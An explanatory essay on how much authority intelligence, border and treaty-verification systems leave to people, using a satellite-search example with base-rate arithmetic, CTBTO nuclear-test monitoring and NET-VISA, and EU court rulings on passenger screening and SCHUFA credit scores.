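# Decision support and automated determination in AI-assisted intelligence: how much authority to leave to people

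## Flags, recommendations and determinations: what separates them

Intelligence services, border agencies, police forces and armies collect far more images, messages and records than their staff can read, so they use software to help process them. Some of this software only flags items for a person to examine, and some recommends a conclusion or a course of action. Tools that leave the judgement to a person are usually called "decision support". Other software produces "automated determinations", which are outputs that officials treat as established facts although no person has checked them or reached the finding independently. How much authority people keep depends on which of these a tool really is, and the agency's own description does not always make that clear.

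In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) date decision support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees; developers now train them on data. Wood and colleagues argue that an objection to one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. Within decision support, they separate tools that process intelligence from tools that nominate or recommend targets. That distinction is sensible, but knowing a tool's technical type is not enough, because the same output can play very different roles.

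### One score, three roles

Suppose a treaty requires governments to declare every facility of a certain kind, and an agency suspects one country of hiding some. The country has 50,000 industrial sites, and 20 of them are undeclared facilities, though the agency doesn't know the number. The agency runs a tool over satellite images of all 50,000 sites, and it gives one site a score of 0.94 out of 1.

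The agency can use the same images, model and score of 0.94 in three ways. It can treat the score as a flag, which puts the site in an analyst's queue, and nothing happens if no analyst opens it. It can turn the score into a recommendation to request an inspection, which a person must accept or reject. Or it can let the software write "undeclared facility" into a database from which diplomats draft a formal protest. That entry is an automated determination, because no person has worked out what the building is before the protest is drafted.

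Flags, recommendations and determinations differ in what the output claims and in what happens if nobody intervenes. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the second difference, whether the machine acts unless a person halts it or waits for a positive instruction. It also distinguishes automated monitoring, which supplies information, from automated action, which issues directives. An output's wording may not match its effect. "Possible match" sounds like a flag, but if the inspection request goes out after 48 hours unless an analyst cancels it, the system acts on every site that the analysts never reach. Similarly, "Facility confirmed" can function as a flag, though a badly worded one, in an office where analysts always start again from the raw images.

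A tool is a prioritisation aid if it ranks or selects items for human attention and its operator claims no more for it than that. This limited claim suits satellite images, which seldom show what an agency wants to know. The nearest real counterpart to the example is the search for hidden AI data centres under proposed international agreements on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite imagery as a highly feasible way to detect the construction of data centres, but warns that it is unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others and may struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. Cooling equipment may be the best clue. Nor can an image show that a building is "undeclared", because someone has to check the building against a list of declared sites. At most, the image tool can support a statement such as "this large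 building has the cooling plant of a data centre". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would accordingly use images to pick out suspect sites for inspectors to visit.

### Finding a fact and acting on it

A determination settles a question of fact, such as whether a site is an undeclared facility. Whether to demand an inspection is a separate decision, which also depends on the treaty, relations with the other government and the consequences of being wrong. A minister may weigh all that for a week before signing and have full authority over the decision, yet contribute nothing to the finding it rests on. "A human makes the final decision" can therefore be true of a system in which a machine determines the facts.

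Conversely, a system can act automatically without making any finding of fact. It might, for example, order a second, sharper photograph of every site that scores above 0.5, with no person involved. Few people would mind, because a mistake would only produce an unnecessary photograph.

The public seems to consider the stakes of a decision together with how much of it is delegated to AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI that differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much of the decision was left to the machine. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

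### Ten levels, four stages

The standard vocabulary for delegation comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how operators control vehicles and mechanical arms at a distance, and sets out a ten-level scale of how much of the work a computer might take over.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
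| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must report afterwards |
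| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if its own rules call for a report |
| 10 | The computer settles whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it |

The step from level 5 to level 6 deserves the most attention because a level 6 system goes ahead with an action when the operator doesn't respond, whereas a level 5 system holds it back. Overworked analysts don't respond most of the time, so two systems with nearly identical screens can behave in opposite ways on a busy day.

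Recommendations fit well at levels 3 to 5. Flags and determinations fit badly because the scale describes choosing and carrying out actions. A tool that writes "undeclared facility" into a database and leaves everything else to diplomats could therefore be rated level 1.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, published in 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting) and gives each stage its own level of automation. In the satellite example, software may schedule the satellite passes and download the images, and it scores all 50,000 sites without help, so acquisition and analysis are both near the top of the scale. People choose the response and carry it out, so selection and action are at the bottom. A critic who calls this system almost fully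 automated and an official who replies that humans decide everything are both correct, but about different stages. In these terms, a determination is high automation at the analysis stage with no person repeating the analysis, whatever the level of human control at later stages.

In practice, systems often automate different stages of a task to different levels. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that carries out the user's chosen action entirely on its own (level 10) but only suggests what the user might conclude from the data (level 4 in the later version of the scale). Many of the tools it covers automate the whole analysis, for instance finding which students need help, and leave users only to agree or disagree with the result. Designers of such tools have skipped a step in the stage model, which is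 to decide separately how much to automate each part of the task. Commercial products also cover several stages. Palantir, an American data company, sells MetaConstellation, a platform that merges feeds from satellites, radars and social media. Wood and colleagues report the company's claim that the platform detects and tracks objects, notifies users when conditions they have set occur, and answers plain-language questions about its recommendations. Because these functions belong to different stages, an overseer would learn very little from a single label for the whole product.

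Later scales, including the car industry's levels of driving automation, derive from the same work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) defines five levels for AI agents by the role left to the user. At level 1, an operator directs every action. By level 4, the agent contacts an approver only when a specified risk requires permission.

### Stated role and actual role

All these scales describe a design, which offices do not always follow. A tool's stated role is where its operator says it falls on the scale of human authority. Its actual role is where it falls in practice, judged by what happens as a result of its output and how often people depart from that output.

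Public documents usually give only a tool's stated role. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines the Canadian government's register of AI systems, in which many entries describe tools as helping staff prioritise their work. According to the Canada Border Services Agency's entry for a name-matching tool, the tool generates ranked matches and security flags. A flag's effect on a traveller depends heavily on whether it is advice to the officer, a mandatory trigger for screening, or an informal cue that officers interpret as they like, but the entry leaves this unclear.

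A tool's actual role can be larger than its stated one because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Experimenters have found this bias in some settings and not in others. The actual role can also be smaller than stated, and a prioritisation aid that everyone ignores has no role at all. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) cites a review of decision support in clinics, where practitioners on average used the tool in only 34.2% of the events in which they could have.

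Having a person somewhere in the process does little to establish meaningful control. For that, Jungherr and colleagues require the person to understand what the system is doing, monitor it as it runs, be able to step in, and answer for the outcome. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", modeled on greenwashing, for the habit of writing "human in the loop" when there is no evidence that any of these conditions is met.

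### Why most of the flags are wrong

How much checking a flag needs depends on how often flags are right, which is hard to judge by intuition. The base rate is the share of examined items that really are what the tool is meant to detect. In the example, it is 20 in 50,000, or 0.04%. Suppose the tool detects 90% of the true sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others (false positives).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
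|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared facilities | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other sites | about 500 | about 49,480 | 49,980 |
| All sites | about 518 | about 49,482 | 50,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are what the tool looks for:

precision = true flags ÷ all flags = 18 ÷ (18 + 500) ≈ 3.5%

With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the rate of wrong flags among the other sites, the general formula is

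precision = *d* × *b* ÷ [*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

which here gives 0.00036 ÷ (0.00036 + 0.009996), again about 3.5%. The tool rarely errs on any single ordinary site. There are just so many ordinary sites that 1% of them swamps the 18 real finds.

An overall accuracy figure hides this. The tool classifies about 99% of the 50,000 sites correctly, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 99.96%. Small balanced tests also make the tool look more reliable than it is in the real search. In a test on 100 known facilities and 100 ordinary sites, it would flag about 90 of the former and one of the latter, for a precision of 99%. The same tool has much lower precision in the real search because the base rate falls from one in two to one in 2,500.

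Whether 3.5% is good or bad depends on how the output is used. The tool is excellent as a source of flags, because a flagged site is nearly 90 times as likely to be a facility as a site picked at random. At 20 minutes a flag, an analyst can review all 518 in about 173 hours, a little over four working weeks, while reviewing all 50,000 sites would take some 16,700 hours, or about eight working years. A one-in-29 chance of finding a facility is ample reason to take another photograph. But if the same 518 outputs are entered in the database as determinations, about 500 of the entries will be false, and a diplomatic protest based on one of them would very probably be mistaken.

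Searches of this kind have worked with people reviewing the results. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, trained image-recognition networks on fewer than 100 Chinese examples and ran them over roughly 88,640 square kilometres of China. The software cut the area that people had to examine to 0.15% of the original, leaving about 2,100 candidate locations. Four people with no experience of imagery analysis reviewed the candidates in an average of 42 minutes. That was 81 times faster than a conventional visual search, and Marcum and colleagues found the accuracy nearly identical, at about 90% on a measure that combines precision with the share of true sites found. The reviewers spent little more than a second on each candidate, which was possible because missile sites have a distinctive layout. An ordinary-looking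 industrial building takes longer to judge, and a view of its roof may not be enough to identify it, however long someone looks.

### Where to set the threshold

The tool produces scores and flags a site only when its score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. Lowering the threshold makes the tool flag more true sites and more false ones. The middle row below is the case already worked through, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates.

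| Threshold | Facilities found | Facilities missed | False flags | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (detects 70%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 14 | 6 | 50 | 22% | 21 hours |
| Middle (detects 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 18 | 2 | 500 | 3.5% | 173 hours |
| Loose (detects 95%, wrongly flags 5%) | 19 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.8% | 839 hours |

Moving from the middle setting to the loose one finds one more facility but adds about 2,000 false flags and 667 hours of work. That may be worthwhile if the facility could hold a secret weapons programme. The data alone can't settle the matter, because it depends on how harmful missing a facility would be compared with the value of an analyst's time. Meyer stresses that people make choices throughout decision support, from whether to build a tool to what an organisation does with its output, and the choice of threshold is one of the most important.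 Someone sets the threshold before any analyst opens an image, and that person often has no responsibility for the cases that follow.

The right threshold also depends on the output's role. A low threshold is reasonable for flags as long as staff can keep up with them. Even the strict threshold is unsuitable for determinations, because 50 of its 64 outputs are false.

### The sites nobody looks at

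When review time is fixed, as it usually is, the threshold in the software stops mattering. In 100 hours, the analysts can examine 300 sites. If they work down the list from the highest score, they will stop at number 300 and leave 218 flagged sites unopened.

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, work out the mathematics for public services such as housing for homeless people, where an agency ranks groups of applicants and serves them in order until the budget runs out. Everyone in a group above the cutoff is certain to receive help, members of the group at the cutoff share what is left, and everyone below receives nothing, however narrowly they missed. Each new arrival in a higher group leaves less for the group at the cutoff. The same happens when satellite images are ranked for review. If a building boom adds 50 refrigerated warehouses with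 high scores, 50 sites near the cutoff lose their review, though nothing about those sites has changed.

The description "it only prioritises" does not fit the roughly 49,482 sites without a flag. An analyst who opens a flagged site can correct the machine, but for unflagged sites the machine's output is final, and in effect it is a determination that there is nothing to see. That determination is nearly always right, but two of the sites are undeclared facilities, and in the agency's files they look exactly like the other 49,480. Analysts can discover false flags by checking them, whereas a missed site produces no record that anyone could review.

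The data centres that surveillance misses are unlikely to be a random sample. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellite surveillance reliably detects data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, but might fail below that size. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to confuse them with. A government that wants to hide its data centres therefore has a reason to keep them small.

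One remedy is to reserve some review time for sites that the tool did not flag. Moon and Guha describe a comparable scheme, in which each category receives a fixed share of the budget so that none falls to zero. That is fairer to people waiting for housing, but it does little for a search at this base rate. If the analysts spent all 100 hours on randomly chosen unflagged sites, they would have about a 1.2% chance of finding at least one of the two missing facilities. An even chance would require examining about 14,500 sites, which would take more than 4,800 hours. Finding nothing in 300 sites would not be very reassuring either, because at the usual 95% confidence that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 1%, or almost 500 hidden facilities.

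Finding the last two probably takes evidence that doesn't depend on how a building looks from above. Koopmanschap and Barten list public documents, sales records, human intelligence and whistleblowers. These sources also provide less information about small facilities, which employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

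## Nuclear-test monitoring: machines detect, analysts review, governments judge

The search for secret nuclear tests has a far lower base rate than the satellite example. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, and its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide sensor network to detect them. *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, by Graham and Le Bras, reports that CTBTO analysts put 666,465 events, mostly earthquakes, into their main bulletin between 2000 and 2020. Six of these events, or about one in 111,000, were nuclear tests, all by North Korea.

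At the organisation's International Data Centre, software detects possible events and analysts check whether they really happened. Governments then judge what caused them.

### From a tremor to a list of events

The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, 11 hydroacoustic stations that listen for sound in the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations that pick up very low-frequency sound in the air. A separate network samples the air for radioactive traces. The ground is never completely still, so software must first separate signals from noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the standard method. The software divides the average strength of the vibration over a short window by the average over a long one, and registers a signal when the ratio passes a threshold. It also measures when the signal arrived, how strong it was and which direction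 it came from.

The next step is association, working out which signals at different stations came from the same source. Seismic waves travel at known speeds, so waves from an event at a given place and time should reach each station at a predictable moment. A program called Global Association divides the Earth's surface into cells and searches for combinations of signals that could have come from a single event in each cell. Many of these combinations include the same signals, so the program has to choose among them.

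Software then produces three successive event lists without human involvement, as CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* explains. The later products build on the third list.

| Product | Made by | Timing | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Event List 1 (SEL1) | Software | 1 hour after recording | Events from the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations |
| SEL2 | Software | 4 hours | Adds auxiliary seismic stations and infrasound |
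| SEL3 | Software | 6 hours | Adds data that arrived late |
| Late Event Bulletin | Analysts | During the review | Every event the analysts save, including small ones |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | Analysts | Target of 10 days, falling to 2 once the treaty is in force | Events that meet a stricter standard, normally including signals at three or more primary stations |
| Standard Event Bulletin | Software | Straight after the reviewed bulletin | The same events, each with a screening category |
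| Standard Screened Event Bulletin | Software | After the categories | The same events, minus those that look natural or non-nuclear |

### What the analysts change

Analysts examine every event in SEL3. They discard the false ones, separate signals the software merged from two events, reunite signals it split, and search for events it missed. Graham and Le Bras report that analysts left about 43% of SEL3 events out of the Late Event Bulletin, and that about 50% did not reach the stricter reviewed bulletin. The second figure includes some real events that too few stations recorded.

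The totals fit those rates. *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, by Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, reports 1.27 million events on the automatic list, SEL3, from June 1999 to May 2023, against 945,000 in the late bulletin and 760,000 in the reviewed bulletin. For every 100 events on the automatic list, about 50 were kept in the reviewed bulletin and analysts added roughly 10 more.

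Two staff estimates of the share of events that software missed are similar. *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts it at about 20% of the late bulletin, and Graham and Le Bras put it at 17% of the reviewed one. Kitov's figure is much higher, at about 40%, since only about 60% of reviewed events start from SEL3. The estimates may cover different periods or match events differently, but even the lowest means that analysts who only checked the machine's list would miss about one reviewed event in six.

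Analysts also correct many of the events they keep. Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis on Primary Array Seismic stations*, found that in 2023 analysts changed the arrival time of 41.8% of signal readings and relabelled the wave type of 32.8%.

These figures are good evidence that SEL3 serves its stated role as a list of flags, since people constantly overrule it. The organisation can measure how often they do so because it keeps the automatic list alongside the reviewed one. If the rejection rate fell sharply, either the software would have improved or the analysts would have stopped checking properly, and someone could find out which.

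### Screening, and the test of October 2006

After analysts release the reviewed bulletin, software tries to screen out events that look natural. Very deep events can't be explosions, because nobody can drill that far. Explosions also tend to produce strong body waves (which pass through the Earth's interior) relative to their surface waves (which travel along the ground).

Villagrán, Mialle and Graham's *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* reports that software is expected to screen out about 32% of events. It does not consider another 35%, because they are below magnitude 3.5, and it lacks the data to judge 19%. The remaining 14% are tested and stay on the screened list. In a year like 2024, with 34,849 reviewed events, that would leave about 4,900 events that the software tested but did not screen out, and nearly 19,000 that it never properly tested. Being on the screened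 list is therefore very weak evidence that an event was a nuclear test.

North Korea's first test, at about 01:35 UTC on 9 October 2006, shows what each stage contributes. Pearce explains in *North Korea* that SEL1 gives preliminary locations for events detected by at least two primary stations, and that most of these events are earthquakes or perhaps mining blasts. Governments could learn from an automatic entry for the test where and when something had happened, but not that it was nuclear. Global Association later built the event in SEL3 from 13 usable signal readings, and the analysts' bulletin gives it a magnitude of 4.1.

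A station in South Korea provided the best clue to the event's cause. It recorded large P-waves, the fast waves that arrive first, followed by much smaller S-waves. A 2002 earthquake in the same region had produced the reverse pattern.

Today's screening software calculates this P-to-S comparison at regional distances but does not use it. According to Villagrán and colleagues, one of the organisation's working groups decided against it because it might screen out a real explosion. The surface-wave comparison probably wouldn't have helped in 2006 either, since Graham and Le Bras list no surface-wave magnitude for that test. The software only had to avoid screening out the event, and experts could then examine the evidence themselves.

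### NET-VISA

Global Association misses too many events. After a 2009 workshop on machine learning, the organisation began developing NET-VISA (Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis), which treats association as a Bayesian probability problem. Its model of how recordings arise includes how often events occur in each region, how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance, how far arrival times differ from predictions, and how many false signals each station produces. NET-VISA then searches for the set of events that best explains all the network's recordings.

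The program proposes possible events from individual signals, attaches other signals to them, and adjusts each event's place, depth, time and size. In simplified form, it scores each candidate as follows:

score = probability of the recordings if the event happened ÷ probability of the same recordings if it did not

If a candidate event did not happen, its signals must be false or the tail of earlier signals. NET-VISA drops candidates that score below 1. An event also becomes less likely if a sensitive station nearby recorded nothing. Older methods generally ignore such stations.

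In routine use from July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's list matched 86.4% of the events in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 69.8% for Global Association. It missed far fewer events but produced only a slightly smaller share of false or substandard ones, with 52.5% of its events not appearing in the bulletin, compared with 55.9% for Global Association. At that rate, NET-VISA cannot replace the analysts.

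The comparison has a weakness, because NET-VISA updates its model every week from the analysts' last 60 days of work. A more independent test used events from 2013 whose locations seismologists knew to within five kilometres. NET-VISA found more of these events than Global Association did, and more than the analysts' bulletin contained. In another test, analysts reviewed 116 additional events that NET-VISA proposed from three days of data they had already finished analysing. They accepted 42 as real, though only six met the standard for the reviewed bulletin.

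A model that bases its predictions on where earthquakes have happened before might miss an explosion in a place with few past earthquakes. NET-VISA's developers therefore gave every location some chance of an event. When they ran it on the 2013 data, the location term for North Korea's test that year was −12.7, which was small compared with the total score of 821.5.

Since January 2018, analysts have reviewed SEL3 first and then the extra events from NET-VISA. Over the next 1,200 days, the late bulletin contained 4.6% more events than in the previous 1,200, or about seven more a day. Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) reported tests of a version of NET-VISA that runs the full pipeline and includes event screening. In *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, Ali, Alamneh and Rambolamanana (2025) report that human scanning for missed events is still essential, and they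 want a better SEL3 so that analysts need to scan less.

Outside the data centre, machine learning now produces earthquake catalogues on a much larger scale. In *TRACE* (2026), a system of AI agents used a pretrained model to pick out about 3.1 million wave arrivals, and other software to group many of them into 140,505 events. That is about as many as appear in four years of the centre's reviewed bulletin. Kitov instead compares new recordings with those of known events nearby. In earlier experiments, analysts who checked the results of this technique found 50% to 70% more events that met the reviewed bulletin's standard.

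More detections mean more work for analysts, who are already short of time. Qorbani and colleagues report that at least 20% of the workload exceeds the analysis unit's capacity, so the unit often needs two outside helpers. The number of analysts has grown only slightly, while the number of events has risen considerably. CTBTO (2025) puts the total cost of the enterprise at about $3.1 billion, with around 80% going to verification.

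### Who decides what it was

Under the treaty text published by CTBTO (2023), the data centre's products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", which remain the responsibility of member states. The centre must give all member states equal access to its raw data and bulletins. A state can also ask the centre to apply the state's own screening criteria, and the results then count as that state's product.

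This arrangement lets a government reject the centre's interpretation without rejecting its data. It also makes clear whether software or an analyst produced a given list, which can be unclear in machine-written intelligence reports. But states with the same access do not all have the same expertise. Villagrán and colleagues count 117 subscriptions to the reviewed bulletin and only 15 to the screened one, and note that the centre's courses for national analysts do not teach the screening categories.

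A dispute in 2026 tested the division of labour. On 6 February, the US official Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. CTBTO (2026) published a statement that day in which its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. Eleven days later, a fuller statement from CTBTO (2026) described two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, and Floyd said the data alone could not establish their cause. Without these details, a reader could easily have taken the first statement as a finding that no test took place.

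The US government put the event's magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Independent experts could also examine the evidence. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organisation, told NPR in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2026) that the wave ratios were consistent with an explosion. But he could neither confirm nor deny a test because the signal was weak and came from a single station. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive.

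A signal from one station cannot satisfy the three-station rule for the reviewed bulletin. The rule excludes much of the noise, but also the faint events that a state hiding a test would try to produce. The reviewed bulletin lists only one event in the surrounding region that day. It came more than an hour later, and Kitov considers it too strong to be the alleged test.

An on-site inspection might settle such a dispute. Under the treaty, an Executive Council decides whether to launch one, and nationals of the accusing and inspected states cannot join the inspection team. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes how some 250 experts practised an inspection in November 2026. Real inspections, the treaty's best means of checking governments' judgements, cannot take place until the treaty enters into force, and in February 2026 nine required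 ratifications were still missing.

### How far the model transfers

Global Association produced about 163 events a day between January 2018 and April 2021, few enough for a small team at the data centre to review every one. An agency that screens millions of messages or travellers has to leave most of them to the machine.

Analysts also have days to study recordings that do not change, while officials who must stop a passenger or respond to an attack often can't wait that long. Seismologists know from physics why explosions and earthquakes produce different waves, and they have confirmed examples from past tests. Analysts assessing whether a person is dangerous have nothing comparable to work from.

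Shared data may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Floyd told Chernenko in an interview published in November 2026, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, that Russia has withdrawn its ratification of the treaty but still operates its monitoring stations and sends their data to Vienna. An intelligence service that relies on intercepted messages or secret informants can't give its raw material to the country it accuses, and often won't show it to allies.

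A treaty on AI data centres could copy more of the nuclear-test system than a secret agency could, since its members could share satellite images and would usually have time to study them. A secret agency could still keep the machine's original output, mark which items a person has reviewed, and give the decision to act to a different office. Those measures would help the agency's own overseers, but outsiders would still have to trust its account of the evidence, which the nuclear-test system was designed to avoid.

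## Passenger screening and credit scores: when European courts treat a score as a decision

Officials who screen air passengers must work faster than the nuclear-test analysts, because airlines send the data only a day or two before departure. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on this kind of screening and, in a separate case, on a German credit score. The rulings help distinguish an output that assists a decision from one that is itself the decision.

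### How a passenger becomes a hit

A passenger name record (PNR) is an airline's file on a booking, with the traveller's name, itinerary, contact details, payment method and baggage details. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records to a national office, the passenger information unit, for every flight between the EU and the rest of the world. The aim is to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, including people the police had no reason to suspect.

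The human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive, which led to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022). According to the judgment, software compares every passenger's record with databases and with "pre-determined criteria". An official at the unit must individually review each match, or hit, "by non-automated means". The official passes the hit on to the police or another authority only if that authority may need to act.

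A database hit means that the passenger appears to be on a list, such as one of people wanted for arrest. The criteria describe suspicious patterns. In its review of the directive, the European Commission (2020) gives examples from national authorities, such as a ticket from a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, a route both longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay. One unit wrote criteria after several drug smugglers were arrested, and these later led to a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin.

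Reviewers can check database hits fairly easily. The typical error is a match with a namesake, which a date of birth or passport number will often expose. Hits on the criteria are harder to check because there is no identity to confirm. The reviewer has to judge whether an odd itinerary has an innocent explanation, perhaps from little more than the booking and the person's earlier trips.

### How often the hits are wrong

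The Commission's review reports that software flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and that reviewers passed on 0.11%. The figures for 2018 were 0.25% and 0.04%. For every million passengers, that means:

| Year | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Discarded | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,500 | 400 | 2,100 | 16% |
| 2019 | 5,900 | 1,100 | 4,800 | 18.6% |

If every passenger whom reviewers passed on really was involved in terrorism or serious crime, and they discarded no one who was, the last column would be the software's precision:

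precision in 2019 = 0.11 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 18.6%

The true precision is lower unless reviewers wrongly discarded many real suspects, because passing a hit on means only that an official thought the passenger was worth examining further. If the police later cleared half of these people, precision in 2019 would have been about 9%. The rates also combine database hits with hits on the criteria, which probably have very different error rates.

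The CJEU said that "at least five out of six" hits in 2018 and 2019 were wrong. That is correct for 2018, when reviewers discarded 84% of hits, but slightly too high for 2019, when they discarded 81.4%. At the 2019 rates, a flight with 200 passengers would produce about one hit, and reviewers would pass on one passenger for every four or five flights.

Reviewers therefore overrule this software even more often than the nuclear-test analysts overrule theirs. Until the unit passes a case on, a hit is a flag in practice as well as in law. The judgment also mentions "false negatives", dangerous passengers whom the software misses, but gives no figure for them. No reviewer looks at the passengers who produce no hit, as with the unflagged satellite sites.

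### What the Court required of the review

The Court described the directive as continuous, untargeted surveillance but upheld it by interpreting it strictly. It accepted the error rate because automated processing had already helped to identify passengers who posed a risk, but added that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly.

The Court therefore ruled that a unit must not pass on a hit unless the human review gives grounds for reasonable suspicion. Each country must give reviewers clear, objective criteria, and the units must document what they do so that others can verify it. If the human and automated results differ, the authorities that receive the case must prefer the human one.

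The Court also ruled that units may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert, so they can't search the wider holdings of intelligence agencies. The software's criteria must take account of circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. The intelligence services may not use the records for general monitoring, because the Court treated the directive's list of purposes as complete.

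Travellers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court, although officials needn't reveal the criteria to them at that stage. If the case goes to court, both the judges and the traveller must be able to examine all the evidence, including the criteria, though the traveller's access can be limited where state security is at risk. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* concludes that the ruling seems to require the authorities to notify people after a hit. Neither the directive nor most of the national laws expressly contain such a duty, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a German forum for constitutional law. Without notice, a passenger whom officers take aside for questioning may never learn that software was the reason.

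Verfassungsblog also objects that the Court never said how many false positives would be too many. A single limit would be hard to justify, because the harm depends on what happens before anyone corrects the error. If an official discards a wrong hit before the flight lands, the passenger loses some privacy, since a stranger has studied their travel records. An error rate above 80% would be indefensible if such hits went straight to armed officers at the gate.

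### Self-learning systems

The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, which the Court read as ruling out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. As a further reason, the Court said that AI can be too opaque for anyone to work out why it produced a particular hit. Reviewers would then be unable to check the reasoning behind the hit, and passengers could not challenge it.

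It isn't clear how much machine learning this excludes. If a unit trains a model on old bookings, tests it and then freezes it, the model no longer changes by itself, so the argument from the word "pre-determined" may not apply. The argument from opacity still applies if nobody can explain the model's hits. Probably neither argument applies to a short list of readable rules that a machine derived from past cases and officials then examined and adopted.

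### A credit score as a decision

The passenger directive expressly requires human review, but most commercial scoring has no such rule of its own and falls under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the dispute behind the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that the article did not cover it because it only calculated a score and left the decision to somebody else.

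A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

The Court applied the three conditions in Article 22. It found the word "decision" broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. On the third condition, a significant effect, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the consumer's score was too low. The Court concluded that the score had a "determining role" and that producing it was itself an automated decision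 when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

SCHUFA's stated role was to supply information, but banks so rarely went against a low score that in practice SCHUFA decided who would not get a loan.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in accountability. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain the score. They might require the bank to explain it, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ could have learned very little from either company.

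The Court interprets Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. An agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The referring court doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

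Another article on Verfassungsblog (2023) questions whether a score is a decision, and notes that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only information at another. A credit agency can't tell which from its own software, but it could ask its clients how often they depart from the score.

Even that rate would be imperfect evidence. A loan officer who studies every low-scoring application and refuses 95% of them because the applicants can't afford the loan produces the same statistics as one who refuses 95% without opening the files. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to look at cases where the score was wrong, or insert a few wrong scores on purpose.

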